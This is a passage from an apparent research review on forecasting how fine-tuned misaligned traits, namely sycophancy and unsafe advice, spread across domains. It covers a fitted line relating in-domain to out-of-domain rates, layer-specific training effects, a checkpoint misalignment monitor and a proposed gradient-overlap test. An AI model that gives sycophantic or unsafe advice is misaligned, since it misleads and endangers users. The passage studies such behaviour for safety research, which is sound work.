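A developer may not need to look inside the model if its behaviour on the training subject already predicts its behaviour elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this with unsafe advice and sycophancy in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the rate of bad behaviour in the training domain, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the rate in another domain, $p_{\text{out}}$, and found approximately

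$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the slope $\beta$ is 0.5 and the outside rate starts at 16%, raising the inside rate from 50% to 84% raises the outside rate to about 31%.

For each pair of domains, the models fell roughly on a single line. When the researchers fitted the line to all but one model and used it to predict the remaining model's results, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Changing the learning rate or limiting the size of the weight changes mostly moved a model along the line.

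Training different layers changed the slope for unsafe advice. With medical training data and questions about home repairs, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37. Steering produced the most unsafe advice when applied to the middle layers, so it didn't reproduce this gradual decline. This fits the gradient account, in which the effect of training depends on which weights change as well as on the activations they produce. For sycophancy, however, training early or late layers gave almost the same line.

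### Comparing the forecasts

The studies make different kinds of prediction, and only some of them are available before training:

| Study | Prediction | When available | Comparison | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Less sycophancy will strengthen refusal | Before training | Random directions could match the direct gain | Three Qwen3.5 models |
| Grant and colleagues | Which vector will protect against another trait | Before training | No competing forecast | Qwen2.5 7B |
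| Nghiem and colleagues | Whether a checkpoint is misaligned | During training | Better than persona vectors, loss and other directions | Four models, with poor transfer to a fifth |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | How often a trait will appear in another domain | After training | Better than predicting the average rate | Five models |

The most accurate forecasts are also the easiest tests. Mukherjee and colleagues' line needs the results of training and predicts only the same trait on a new subject. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor needs a partly trained model and many labelled examples from earlier runs. Grant and colleagues' cosine needs none of this, but it has been shown to work across traits for only one pair. The only prediction about refusal, which came from a plausible argument about eagerness to please, failed for direct requests.

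None of these studies uses the overlap of weight gradients to forecast how training on one safety disposition will change another. Nadaf's forecast comes closest, but it concerns emergent misalignment. A direct test would compute gradients for refusal, honesty and sycophancy before training, separately for prompts with and without pressure. The overlap of these gradients would then have to predict the measured changes better than activation cosines do, and better than a simple list of the behaviours that training usually changes most.
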